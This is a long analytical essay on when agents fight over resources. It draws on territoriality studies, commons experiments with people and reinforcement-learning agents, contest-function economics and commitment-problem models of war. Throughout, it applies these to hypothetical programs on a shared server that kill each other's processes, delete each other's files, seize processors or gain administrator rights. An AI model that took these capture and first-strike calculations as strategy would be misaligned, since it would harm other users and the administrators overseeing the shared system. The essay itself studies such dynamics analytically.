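In 1978, the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied the idea to people, arguing that we should expect them to defend territories where resources are dense and predictable. Simple arithmetic suggests why density matters. Suppose a forager needs 100 units of food a day. At one unit per square metre, the forager needs a square of land with 10-metre sides, which has 40 metres of border to watch. At four units per square metre, a square with 5-metre sides is enough, and its border is half as long, at 20 metres.

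Unpredictable food is harder to defend because an owner has to guard a place even when it is empty. If each patch has food on one day in five, and nobody can tell which day, an owner must guard five patches to get as much on average as one reliable patch would provide. A moving shoal of fish is even harder to defend because the boundary would have to move with it.

These calculations cover only the effort of defending a border of a given length. A dense and reliable food supply is also more attractive to intruders, so an owner may have to fight more often for each metre it defends. The apple game avoids this complication because its walls made a region easier to guard without changing the number of apples inside. In nature, richer food is likely to change both how easily an owner can keep others out and how hard they try to get in.

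People do not always behave as this theory predicts. *Territoriality Among Human Foragers* (Cashdan, 1983) compared accounts of four Bushman groups, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, and found that the most territorial groups lived where resources were sparsest and most variable. This may be because people can exclude others without patrolling a border. If visitors have to ask permission before using a waterhole, for instance, controlling a large area around it may take little more effort than controlling a small one.

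Another reason for caution in applying the animal evidence to agents with unrelated goals is that animals may benefit just from keeping others from breeding. Brown suggests that large territories might persist even when food is plentiful, because birds without a territory can't breed and the owner's descendants then make up more of the next generation. An agent rendering a film benefits from stopping another agent's protein folding only if that leaves it with processors it can use.

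### People who divided the space

Laboratory experiments can show what happens when people don't have to fight for ownership. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (2008), Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues had 165 students collect tokens in groups of five. Each student steered a dot around a shared on-screen grid of 20 by 50 cells and earned one cent per token. As with the apples, new tokens appeared faster where there were more tokens nearby, and an empty area stayed empty.

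In the first round, anyone could collect tokens anywhere. The students, who could not talk to each other, emptied the screen in 82 seconds on average, and it stayed empty for about three minutes. They collected about 180 tokens each, while Janssen and colleagues estimate that a patient group could have collected about 540 each.

Before the second round, the experimenters divided the screen into five equal plots for some groups. Other groups could vote for the same division, and each member who voted for it had to pay 50 tokens. The division took effect if at least three of the five members paid. Of the 100 students who could vote, 46 paid, and 9 of the 20 groups adopted the division.

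| Second round | Tokens per person | Seconds until the last token |
|---|---|---|
| **Group did not vote for plots** | 178 | 86 |
| **Group voted for plots** | 278 | 290 |
| **Experimenters imposed plots** | 289 | 319 |

The plots had no walls, and students could still take tokens from each other. A computer detected each theft with a probability of 10 per cent and fined the thief 5 tokens for the first detected theft, 10 for the second and 15 for each one after that. A student who had never been caught could therefore expect to gain half a token by stealing one. After one fine, the student could expect to break even, and after two or more, to lose half a token.

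Students stole about 16 tokens each, mostly from just over the border. They stole more when a neighbour's plot held more tokens than their own, and there was no clear sign that they were retaliating against neighbours who had stolen from them. About 30 per cent never stole. Exclusion was therefore far from perfect, but most of the tokens a student left to multiply were still there later, so the supply lasted more than three times as long.

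The students also had much less to fight over than the agents in the walled apple game. The rule gave everyone an equal plot at the same moment, so nobody could gain by seizing one first, and the students couldn't remove a neighbour. Their results suggest that exclusion can protect a resource without a struggle for ownership if everyone gets a share, but they don't show whether students who could remove their neighbours would have respected the borders.

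When the third round opened the whole screen to everyone again, many groups emptied it as quickly as before. Groups that had voted for plots averaged 1,002 tokens per group, up from 892 in the first round. But within those groups, the students who had voted against plots now collected more than those who had voted for them. Some students seem to have kept harvesting slowly, while the others took what they left.

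People can also divide a space without anyone enforcing the division. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, kept the resource open to everyone in all three rounds but let participants talk face to face between them. Without communication, groups quickly exhausted the resource. Once they could talk, they informally agreed to divide the space and use the resource more slowly. People who had taken part in an earlier experiment with private plots agreed on good rules sooner, copying the system they already knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to reach the same level of resource use but came up with a wider variety of rules.

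These groups got much of the benefit of exclusion through promises alone, and settled conventions of ownership might let agents do the same. The agents in Perolat and colleagues' experiment could not talk or make promises, so they could control who entered an area only by force. People and agents had different tasks in the two experiments, so the comparison does not show that people are less inclined to fight than learning agents.

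### Rooms with one door or two

DeepMind later included the apple commons in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a standard set of more than 50 games for testing learning agents. The game, called Commons Harvest, has three versions. Open has no rooms to defend. In Closed, a single agent can guard a room of apples because it has only one entrance. In Partnership, each room has two entrances and needs two guards. Apples also grow back more slowly than in the 2017 version, with a chance of at most 0.025 per step, so recovery from overharvesting takes longer.

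According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), agents inside a room with one entrance reliably learned to harvest sustainably. Leaving apples for later benefited them only after they had learned to hit intruders coming down the corridor. This agrees with the original 2017 experiment but is not an independent replication, because Joel Leibo worked on both projects and the 2021 account relies partly on the earlier results.

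The agents could in principle have preserved the apples more fairly by taking turns in the room. Agapiou and colleagues say they had never seen agents learn to do this on their own. Their scoring also did not measure fairness, because it was the average reward of the agents they were testing, which is the same whether one agent collects 100 apples or ten agents collect 10 each.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which Leibo also co-authored, rebuilds all three maps in faster software and measures cooperation by how many apples are left on the map. That works as a measure of restraint in the open game. In a closed room, though, a lone guard that hits everyone else on sight would also keep the apples growing, so a high count could mean either peaceful sharing or successful exclusion.

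Agents may be able to avoid over-use without walls if they are trained with a different learning method. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a method designed to find cooperative solutions in Commons Harvest Open. Five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two agents that harvested selfishly. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an ordinary self-interested learner scores 1, the new agents averaged 1.63, well above the other methods tested. So low excludability makes over-use more likely but not inevitable.

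A group, as well as a single owner, can exclude others from a resource. In the model in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), agents can open their local resources to everyone, only to members of their own group, or to nobody. They may also monitor those they admit and exclude individuals based on how they harvest. A group that reserves a resource for its members must keep outsiders out and also stop its own members from taking too much.

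Partnership combines these problems, because each guard has to rely on the other to watch the second entrance and to leave enough apples for more to grow back. If one fails at either task, the other's restraint mainly benefits somebody else. In early work, the designers found that the best learning agents of the time had great difficulty developing this kind of trust.

The researchers needed reliable partners for their tests, so they trained some agents with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Those agents learned to treat the line almost like a wall. Each stayed on its own side, guarded its own entrance and harvested sustainably. The penalty in effect divided one room with two doors into two rooms with one door each, so the agents could protect the apples without learning to trust each other.

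## The means of attack: what taking costs and how often it works

An agent can guard a room of apples only because the game gives it a beam. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, the agents could compete only by harvesting faster. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, compares conflict to a race that a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the opponent. Scarcity and rivalry in use make a resource worth having, but the environment determines whether an agent can attack others to get it, what the attacker loses by trying, and how often the attack works. If the server's operating system lets each program kill only its own processes, the film renderer and the protein folder can compete for processors but can't attack each other.

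*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) counts an interaction as conflict if each side spends resources on efforts that counteract the other's. This definition covers lawsuits and lobbying as well as war, and it includes arming that never leads to a fight. Under this definition, two programs that keep petitioning the administrator for each other's quota would be in conflict, even if neither could interfere with the other's processes.

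### A contest between two agents

Economists usually model such a struggle with a contest function, which gives an agent's chance of winning from the efforts of both sides. In the most common version, that chance is

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

where x is the agent's own effort, y is its rival's, and m is a positive number called decisiveness. Effort can be anything an agent gives up in order to fight, such as time or energy. If the prize is worth V and neither side gets its effort back, the agent's expected payoff is

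V × xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ) − x

The agent should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. In terms of the derivative, this means

V × m xᵐ⁻¹ yᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)² = 1

Two identical agents face the same condition and choose the same effort. Substituting x for y turns the left side into Vm/(4x), so each agent's effort is

x = mV/4

Each agent wins half the time, so its expected payoff is V/2 − mV/4. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, derive the same result and note that both agents would gain if they could agree to split the prize without arming. But an agent that disarmed alone would lose the whole prize to a rival that armed even slightly.

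The table gives the results for a prize of 100.

| Decisiveness (m) | Effort by each agent | Expected payoff to each | Chance of winning with twice the rival's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 12.5 | 37.5 | 59% |
| **1** | 25 | 25 | 67% |
| **2** | 50 | 0 | 80% |

When m is 1, the two agents use up half the prize by fighting over it, and when m is 2 they use up all of it. Above 2, the formula would give each agent a negative payoff, so they cannot settle at that level because either would do better to make no effort.

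Decisiveness (m) is how reliably the side that tries harder wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a higher m as less noise in the outcome. On the server, m would be low if commands to kill a process succeeded or failed mostly at random, and high if the program that sent slightly more of them nearly always won. As m goes to infinity, the larger force is certain to win. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that Lanchester's equations of military combat describe this extreme case.

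Decisiveness also affects whether a patch of apples is worth fighting over. Permanent ownership of the six-apple patch in the previous section was worth about 10.5 apples. If m is 1, two agents contesting it would each spend 2.6 apples' worth of effort and expect to end up with 2.6, which is less than the 3 each would get by stripping the patch together. If m is 0.5, each would spend 1.3 and expect 3.9, so both would do better by fighting than by stripping the patch.

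### Expensive attacks and strong defences

If each unit of effort costs c instead of 1, the same calculation gives an effort of mV/(4c), so each agent still spends mV/4. Doubling c therefore halves the number of attacks, but the agents waste as much as before. In contrast, an agent can avoid a fixed loss, such as an injury, only by staying out of the fight, so if the loss is large enough, no fight is worth starting.

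An advantage for one side can also reduce the waste. Skaperdas and Vaidya add a number ψ, which is the chance that one side wins when both make the same effort. A value above one half could represent better weapons or favourable geography. If m is 1, both sides' equilibrium effort is

ψ(1 − ψ)V

Agents spend most on fighting when neither has an edge. For a prize of 100, each side spends 25 when they are evenly matched, 16 when ψ is 0.8 and 9 when ψ is 0.9. With ψ at 0.8, the favoured side expects a net gain of 64 and the other side a net gain of 4. The fall in spending supports the previous section's suggestion that a guard with a clear advantage over intruders may have to fight less.

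### When neither side arms

The contest function above rules out peace. If neither agent makes any effort, each expects half the prize, but either could raise its chance to 100 per cent with the smallest possible effort. Hirshleifer considers this a crucial flaw, since peace and surrender both happen in the real world. The 1989 paper proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio:

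1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k measures how much a given difference in effort affects the chance of winning. An agent that makes no effort still has some chance of winning. If neither side has armed, the first unit of effort raises an agent's expected winnings by about kV/4. That unit also lowers its payoff by 1, so neither agent has a reason to arm as long as kV is 4 or less. For example, peace is an equilibrium if k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side.

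In another of Hirshleifer's examples, k is still 0.04, but the prize is worth 400 to one agent and 100 to the other. The first agent puts in about 66 units of effort and the second gives up, which leaves it a 6.7 per cent chance of winning. This matters for agents with unrelated goals because the same resource will often be worth much more to one of them, and in this example that difference leads the other to surrender instead of fighting back.

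Hirshleifer expects the ratio version to suit an open battlefield, where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effect. The difference version suits places with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. An environment with good hiding places may have less fighting, because an attacker cannot take everything, even from an undefended agent.

### Anarchy and its breakdown

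So far the prize has been fixed, and an agent's ability to fight has not depended on what it owns. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studies agents that use their resources both to produce and to fight. Anarchy here means that participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. A later version (2009) gives examples such as gold miners facing claim jumpers and male elephant seals fighting over females.

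In such a system, each side holds part of the resources and spends some of its income on defending them or raiding the other. Hirshleifer finds that the system can last only if decisiveness is low enough and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise it may become a hierarchy or what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, where nobody holds any resources and everyone consumes what they find as they move about. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves around too much to be worth defending.

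A simplified example shows why decisiveness matters. One side starts with 60 fields and the other with 40. Each spends the same fraction of its harvest on its army, and after every round they divide all the fields according to the contest function. The table shows how many fields the larger side holds.

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **After 1 round** | 55 | 60 | 69 |
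| **After 2 rounds** | 53 | 60 | 84 |
| **After 3 rounds** | 51 | 60 | 96 |
| **After 4 rounds** | 51 | 60 | 99.8 |

A lead shrinks if m is below 1, and if m is above 1 it grows until one side has practically everything. A lead can grow because the side with more fields can support more soldiers. In Gathering, apples do not make an agent's beam stronger, so an early lead cannot grow this way. Processors are more like fields, because a program that captures some can use them to run further attacks.

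The need for a minimum income can end anarchy sooner. If two equal sides each choose how much to spend on fighting to have the most left over in the long run, each spends a fraction m/(2 − m) of its income. With 50 fields each, that leaves a side with the harvest of 33 fields when m is 0.5, 25 when m is two-thirds and only 9 when m is 0.9. A side that needs the harvest of 10 fields to survive could not last when m is 0.9, even though neither side would tend to take over the other.

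These calculations treat each side as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, considers groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to someone else, and finds that anarchy can then survive even when m is well above 1, though it becomes gradually less stable as decisiveness rises. A thousand copies of a program that all follow one plan would be closer to Hirshleifer's single actor than an army of a thousand people with their own interests would be.

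### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer found that when everyone can take from everyone else, the poorer side often narrows the gap with the richer one, though one might expect the richer side to gain. He called this the paradox of power. In the version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas present, each side divides its resources between fighting and production, and the winner takes everything both have produced.

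Suppose one side has 25 units, the other has 15, and m is 1. Putting another unit into fighting brings either side the same benefit and loses it the same amount of production, so in equilibrium both put in 10. That is 40 per cent of the richer side's resources and two-thirds of the poorer side's. Together they produce 20 units with what is left, and each expects to get 10. The poorer side ends up with as much as the richer side, but both have less than they would have had without fighting.

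Hirshleifer calls this equality the strong form of the paradox. It occurs only if the poorer side has enough resources to match the richer side's effort. When m is 1, the poorer side needs more than a third of the richer side's resources. In the weak form, the gap narrows but does not close. The table shows a much more unequal case, in which the poorer side puts everything it has into fighting whether m is 1 or 4.

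| | Richer side | Poorer side | Poorer side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fighting** | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| **Fighting, m = 1** | 18.7 | 8.6 | 32% |
| **Fighting, m = 4** | 26.4 | 1.9 | 7% |

At m = 1, the poorer side more than doubles its income, so it has good reason to prefer a world where it can raid. At m = 4, effort matters so much that the richer side, which puts in more, nearly always wins, and the poorer side ends up further behind. Incomes may also end up unequal if production works differently, for instance if each extra unit a side puts into production adds less than the one before.

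*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people in total, and the results supported the paradox. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) attributes it to poorer contenders putting a larger share of their resources into fighting. As in the table, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when decisiveness is high enough. But people's efforts in laboratory contests vary widely, so the theory is better at predicting whether a change in m will raise or lower effort than at predicting what any one person will do.

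### Fear and the first strike

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them attack for gain, for safety and for reputation. He called the second motive "diffidence", which then meant distrust. The contest models above mostly concern gain. Distrust becomes important when an agent that strikes first is more likely to win.

Suppose two agents can share a resource peacefully and get 50 each. If either attacks, they fight for all 100, and each loses 20 from fighting, whether it wins or not. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning and expects a net 30. If only one attacks, it wins with probability a. The last column shows how likely an agent must think the other is to attack before it does better by attacking too.

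| First striker's chance of winning (a) | Payoff from attacking a peaceful agent | Payoff from suffering such an attack | Attack if the other's chance of attacking is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 30 | 30 | Never worthwhile |
| **60%** | 40 | 20 | Above 50% |
| **65%** | 45 | 15 | Above 25% |
| **68%** | 48 | 12 | Above 10% |
| **70%** | 50 | 10 | Above 0% |

An agent gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour only if *a* is above 70 per cent. Between 50 and 70 per cent, the game is a Stag Hunt, with fear but no greed. Both agents would prefer peace, yet each may attack because it thinks the other might. As the advantage of striking first grows, less suspicion is needed to start a fight.

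Each side's suspicion can also increase the other's. In an example from Thomas Schelling, a homeowner with a gun surprises a burglar who also has one. Both may prefer that the burglar leave, but each has a reason to shoot first. The homeowner may think the burglar harmless and still worry that the burglar is frightened enough to shoot.

*War or peace?* (2006) follows Hobbes in distinguishing moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, from dominators, who would rather exploit others. It criticises earlier theories for assuming that everyone in anarchy has the same preferences. In the table's terms, when a is 68 per cent, a moderate has reason to attack a stranger if more than a tenth of the population are dominators. Moderates can work this out about each other, so they have reason to fear other moderates too. A few aggressive agents, or even a mistaken belief that some exist, could therefore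 start fights among agents that want only to be left alone.

On the server, the danger is greatest if one command can shut down a rival before it responds. During the Cold War, the superpowers reduced a similar danger by building forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Protecting a program's ability to respond would lower a, and with it the reason to attack out of fear, but protecting only its ability to attack would not.

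### What people do when they can steal

The models assume that agents take whatever it benefits them to take. Laboratory experiments suggest that people often start out this way but don't always continue. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), participants could give resources to others, try to take them, or resist an attempt, which caused losses on both sides. Many began by taking but shifted over time to giving voluntarily and receiving something in return later. They could still take, and the instructions had not suggested this shift. Participants had plenty at different times, which gave them a reason to help each other.

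*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* describes an experiment in which people could specialise in producing goods and exchange them, but could also steal from each other at no cost. Some groups still came to respect property, after organising themselves and persuading their members that everyone would benefit if nobody stole. Letting people buy private protection in other versions of the experiment tended to make average outcomes worse. One possible reason, based on contest models, is that each person's spending on protection uses up resources and may only push thieves towards someone else.

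People playing the same game can start out behaving differently. In an experiment across several countries, Campos-Ortiz and Putterman found that people from countries with higher trust were more likely to refrain from theft at first and put more of their resources into production. The contest models have no term for such differences because they derive effort only from the prize, the costs and the contest function.

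*Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* used software agents to predict what people would do when anyone could take anything. The researchers had built agents that behaved like people when property was secure. These agents returned favours and otherwise tried small changes, keeping those that worked. The predictions failed because people invented a convention of taking from each other by mutual consent, in effect using theft to trade, while the agents could only adjust what they were already doing.

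### Agents that learn by trial and error

Agents can reach the contest equilibrium without solving any equations, by repeatedly responding to each other's effort. Suppose m is 1, the prize is 100, and two agents take turns choosing the best reply to the other's last effort. The best reply to an effort of y is 10√y − y. If one agent starts at 4, the other replies with 16, the first with 24 and the other with just under 25, where they stay. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) proves that identical agents get close to the equilibrium very quickly this way, but that even two agents may never settle if they differ from each other. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extends the result for identical agents to cases where each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

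Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) show in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that agents that move continuously towards their best reply converge to the equilibrium even when their costs differ. This matters for agents with unrelated goals, which are unlikely to have the same costs or value the prize equally.

The learners in Gathering match these models less closely, because they do not know the prize or the contest function and they choose whether to fire instead of setting a level of effort. They must learn from experience whether attacking increases their reward, which takes longer when luck strongly affects the outcome. The contest models are therefore more useful for predicting that aggression will rise with the value of the prize, as it did when tagged agents stayed away for longer, than for predicting how much agents will fight.

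Learners also meet repeatedly, so they can learn to retaliate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tested this in a pricing game between two firms run by Q-learners, which estimate future rewards much as the agents in Gathering do. When one firm cut its price, a far-sighted rival with a discount factor of 0.95 cut its own by 1.27 times as much in the next period. The first firm was worse off by 0.87 times the profit it would make in a one-off equilibrium. Rivals with a discount factor of 0 hardly responded, and the price cut barely changed the first firm's profit. The equilibrium of a one-off contest does not include this deterrent. Greater patience does not always reduce conflict, though, since more patient agents in Gathering fired more often.

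Learners that never reason about each other's intentions learn to fear others only by being attacked, but random exploration at the start of training makes some attacks almost certain. An agent in Gathering that acts entirely at random fires 12.5 per cent of the time. In the first-strike table, that rate would make attacking the better choice when a is 68 per cent, but not when it is 65 per cent. Random exploration could therefore lead two learners into a lasting fight, even though neither would gain by attacking a peaceful rival.

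Language models can consider what a rival might do before it acts. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes pricing agents that write down hypotheses about how an opponent will respond and choose their next price accordingly. This ability could let them recognise that a rival only wants to be left alone, or make them suspect an attack that nobody has planned. They do not necessarily retaliate reliably, though. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, five language models responded to a rival's price cut with cuts 2 to 43 per cent as large, and the rival came out ahead against three of them.

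## Reversibility: whether a capture can be undone

A firm can respond to a rival's price cut because the cut leaves it in business. Some attacks leave the victim unable to respond, so the attacker need not fear retaliation. An agent's reasons to attack therefore depend partly on how long the effects last.

An agent that loses a resource may get it back. If the film renderer takes over the protein folder's processors, the folder may take them back, an administrator may step in, or the renderer's reservation may expire. A rival can remove the agent itself. A killed program may restart from its saved results within a minute, or it may never run again because the rival deleted its files. A fight can also damage the resource. Killing jobs does no harm to processors, but a fleet that wins a war over fishing grounds may find too few fish left to breed.

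Different kinds of irreversibility change incentives in different ways. Agents have more reason to fight when nobody can undo a capture, and less when nobody can repair the damage from fighting. Permanently removing an agent also prevents it from retaliating.

### When a lasting capture pays

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two agents that can either share a resource while staying armed or fight for permanent control of it. In a simplified version, the resource yields one unit per period. If the agents share it, each takes half a unit per period and spends *a* on arms, because neither trusts the other to disarm.

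Alternatively, they can fight once. They arm for that period as usual, the fight destroys a share φ of the period's output, and each has an even chance of winning. From then on the winner takes the whole unit and needs no arms, because the loser is gone for good. With a discount factor γ, each agent's expected payoffs are

sharing: (1/2 − a) / (1 − γ)

fighting: (1 − φ)/2 − a + γ / (2(1 − γ))

and fighting is better when

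γa / (1 − γ) > φ/2

The left side is the value of the arms that the agent will no longer have to buy. The right side is its expected share of the destruction. Future output cancels out because an even chance of the whole unit is worth as much on average as half a unit for certain, so the agents gain from fighting only because it ends their need to keep buying arms.

If a is 0.1 and φ is 0.4, an agent gains from fighting when γ is above two-thirds. With γ at 0.5, it saves 0.1 and loses 0.2. With γ at 0.9, it saves 0.9 and still loses 0.2, because the savings continue for as long as the capture lasts but the destruction happens once.

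A permanent capture is therefore not enough to make fighting worthwhile. If the server's operating system protects each program's half of the processors, a is 0, and neither program gains by fighting, however patient it is. A program also gains nothing by fighting if it can use only 80 per cent of the processors. Winning would give it 0.8 per period, so an even chance of winning is worth 0.4, which it already gets from sharing and arming.

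The agents in this model have no false beliefs about each other, so they don't fight by mistake. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue more generally that the rewards of war can compound when doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow. An agent that settles gives up part of today's output and the chance of a permanent advantage.

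Patience can also increase the arms spending needed to keep the peace. When McBride and Skaperdas let agents choose how much to spend on arms, the prize includes all future output. If a fight would destroy half of one period's output, the prize is worth 9.5 periods of output when γ is 0.9 and 19.5 when γ is 0.95. With a decisiveness of 1, each agent spends a quarter of the prize on arms, as in the contests of the previous section. When γ is 0.9, that is about 2.4 periods of output. Agents that fight spend it once, while agents that settle would have to spend it every period, which is more than the resource yields in a period.

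*The Costs of Conflict* questions the assumption that fighting does the same damage however heavily the two sides are armed, and finds cooperation more likely when better-armed agents do more damage. In the simplified formula, with φ fixed at 0.4, doubling a from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the value of γ at which fighting becomes worthwhile from two-thirds to one-half. But if φ is always four times a, doubling a also doubles the destruction, so the threshold stays at two-thirds.

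### Captures that lapse

Suppose the capture lapses with probability r in each period, returning the agents to sharing under arms. The winner then keeps the resource from one period to the next with probability only 1 − r, so γ(1 − r) replaces γ in the formula. With γ at 0.9 and the same values of a and φ, fighting stops being worthwhile once r is above about 0.26, which means a capture lasts less than about four periods on average.

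Below that threshold, the agents will fight again each time a capture lapses. Making captures slightly easier to undo can therefore increase the number of fights.

| Chance that a capture lapses (r) | Value of the arms saved by one fight | Expected share of the destruction | Fights in 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 |
| **0.1** | 0.43 | 0.20 | About 10 |
| **0.2** | 0.26 | 0.20 | About 20 |
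| **0.25** | 0.21 | 0.20 | About 25 |
| **0.3** | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 |

An administrator who restores the original shares after every capture would stop the fighting only by acting quickly enough. Otherwise, the two programs would fight again after each restoration.

The threshold for γ also depends on who can undo the capture. In the table, a third party or the passage of time undoes it, without any effort from the agents. If the loser has to retake the resource by force, the winner must keep spending on arms to prevent this, and only the loser's spending ends. That halves the expected saving and raises the threshold from two-thirds to 0.8. If the loser also keeps its arms in the hope of retaking the resource, the fight saves nothing, so neither agent has a reason to start it.

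All of this depends on a fight destroying something. When a fight destroys almost nothing, as when automated editors revert each other's changes on Wikipedia, even very brief captures may be worth repeating.

### Damage that lasts

So far the fight has destroyed part of one period's output. Suppose instead that it permanently reduces output by a share φ, as when fighting kills the breeding stock of a fishery. Fighting now pays when

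γa > φ/2

With a at 0.1 and φ at 0.4, the lasting damage outweighs the benefit of a permanent capture: agents would fight only if γ were above 2, which is impossible. Even the most patient agents would fight only if the permanent loss were below 20 per cent.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds a similar condition for two states that care greatly about the future. At least one of them prefers war if fighting would destroy less than they together spend on defending the status quo. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Eisenhower apparently thought deterrence would work but might be too expensive to keep up.

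Lasting damage affects agents that harvest without fighting differently, because each may hurry to take what another might destroy. In Factory of the Commons, a game in Agapiou and colleagues' Melting Pot 2.0, three players turn blue cubes into apples. One machine turns a cube into an apple and a new cube, while another turns a cube into two apples and no cube. The factory receives no other cubes, so a group that always uses the second machine soon runs out.

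A player alone with one cube should use the first machine, which can supply apples for the whole episode. As with the patch of six apples, the risk of losing out to others can reverse this choice. If somebody else is more likely than not to take the cube after each use, the player can expect fewer than 2 apples from the first machine and should use the second. If the cubes regrew quickly, the player would lose little by leaving one for somebody else.

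The same danger can give players a reason to keep others away. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that a player among wasteful companions would do well to protect a supply of cubes where the others can't see it. Two trained players who meet one wasteful visitor could grapple it and shove it away from the cubes. These are the designers' expectations, not observations of trained agents. Still, they show how irreparable damage may deter a destructive fight over a resource and encourage a less destructive fight to protect it.

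### Promises that agents cannot keep

A fight that destroys something leaves less to divide, so there is usually some division that both sides would have preferred to fighting. Powell calls their failure to agree on it the inefficiency puzzle. One possible explanation is that each side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Another is a commitment problem, in which both sides know an agreement would be better than fighting but at least one can't be relied on to keep it.

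Suppose a fight would permanently reduce the server's output by a tenth. The film renderer has an even chance of winning today but will have only a 30 per cent chance tomorrow, because the protein folder is about to get a faster way of shutting down other programs. If the renderer fights now, it can expect 45 per cent of the original output in every period. If it waits, the folder could expect 63 per cent from a fight tomorrow and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave the renderer with at most 37 per cent.

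The folder could give the renderer all of today's output as compensation, but the renderer would still do better to fight if its discount factor were above about 0.87. A promise of 45 per cent in every period would prevent the fight and leave the folder with 55 per cent, but the folder would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

In Powell's version of this problem, a sufficiently patient side fights if

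Δ(1 − d) > d

where d is the share of output that fighting destroys and Δ is how far that side's chance of winning is about to fall. With d at 0.1, a fall of more than 11 percentage points is enough.

This reasoning also depends on whether a capture can be undone. The renderer fights today because winning would let it keep the processors even after the folder becomes stronger. If the folder could use its new capability to retake them tomorrow, winning today would help the renderer very little.

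Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, identified three situations in which states may be unable to make binding agreements, and Powell argues that they share this mechanism. In the first, one side is about to grow stronger, as in the server example. In the second, striking first brings an advantage, so an agent that waits gives that advantage to its rival. In the third, the states are bargaining over a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, so a concession weakens whoever makes it and invites further demands.

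Captured processors are also a source of power, but this does not make every concession dangerous. As Powell recounts, Fearon later showed that two states need not fight over territory that is a source of power if each small concession changes their chances of winning only slightly. The stronger side can then make a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept. The states fight only if a concession would cause a sudden jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. If fighting permanently destroys a tenth of the output, the jump must again be about 11 percentage points. A program that gains one processor at a time is therefore less of a threat than one that is about to gain administrator rights.

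Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) find none of the existing versions of the commitment problem satisfactory. One difficulty is that a fight can end the problem for good only if it removes the loser or weakens it permanently, and few wars between states do either. Most losers survive, rebuild and may become dangerous again. Programs may fit the models better in this respect, since deleting a program and all its copies would end the contest. But a backup the attacker can't reach would bring the problem back.

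### Why a longer future can favour peace or war

According to a standard result in game theory, agents are better able to cooperate when they care more about the future. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, and suppose that each agent will cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 per round. One that defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is worth more when

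3/(1 − γ) > 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

which holds when γ is above one-third. The threat works because the victim is still there in the next round and can punish the defector. When an attack removes the victim permanently, patience increases the value of winning and there is nobody left to carry out the punishment.

McBride and Skaperdas tested this second case with 72 students in Los Angeles. In each match, two students competed over 100 points per round, and each chose either "split" or "flip". If both chose split, each received 50 points minus a 30-point fee that represented arms, so they earned 20 per round for as long as the match lasted. If either chose flip, the computer picked a winner at random. In the first round, the fight destroyed 30 points, the winner earned 40, and the loser lost 30. In every later round, the winner received all 100 points with no fee, and the loser received nothing.

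The students chose once per match and knew the probability that each round would be followed by another. This probability served as the discount factor. In the formula, a and φ are both 0.3, so fighting should be worthwhile when the probability is above one-third.

| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if they fight | Students who chose flip | Pairs that split |
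|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| **0.5** | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| **0.75** | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future led to much more conflict. McBride and Skaperdas used the same three probabilities as Dal Bó, whose earlier experiment found that a longer future increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two results are consistent because only Dal Bó's players could respond to a defection in later rounds.

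In the one-round matches, about a quarter of students chose flip, even though it lowered their expected earnings. Because either student could start a fight alone, about half of the pairs fought.

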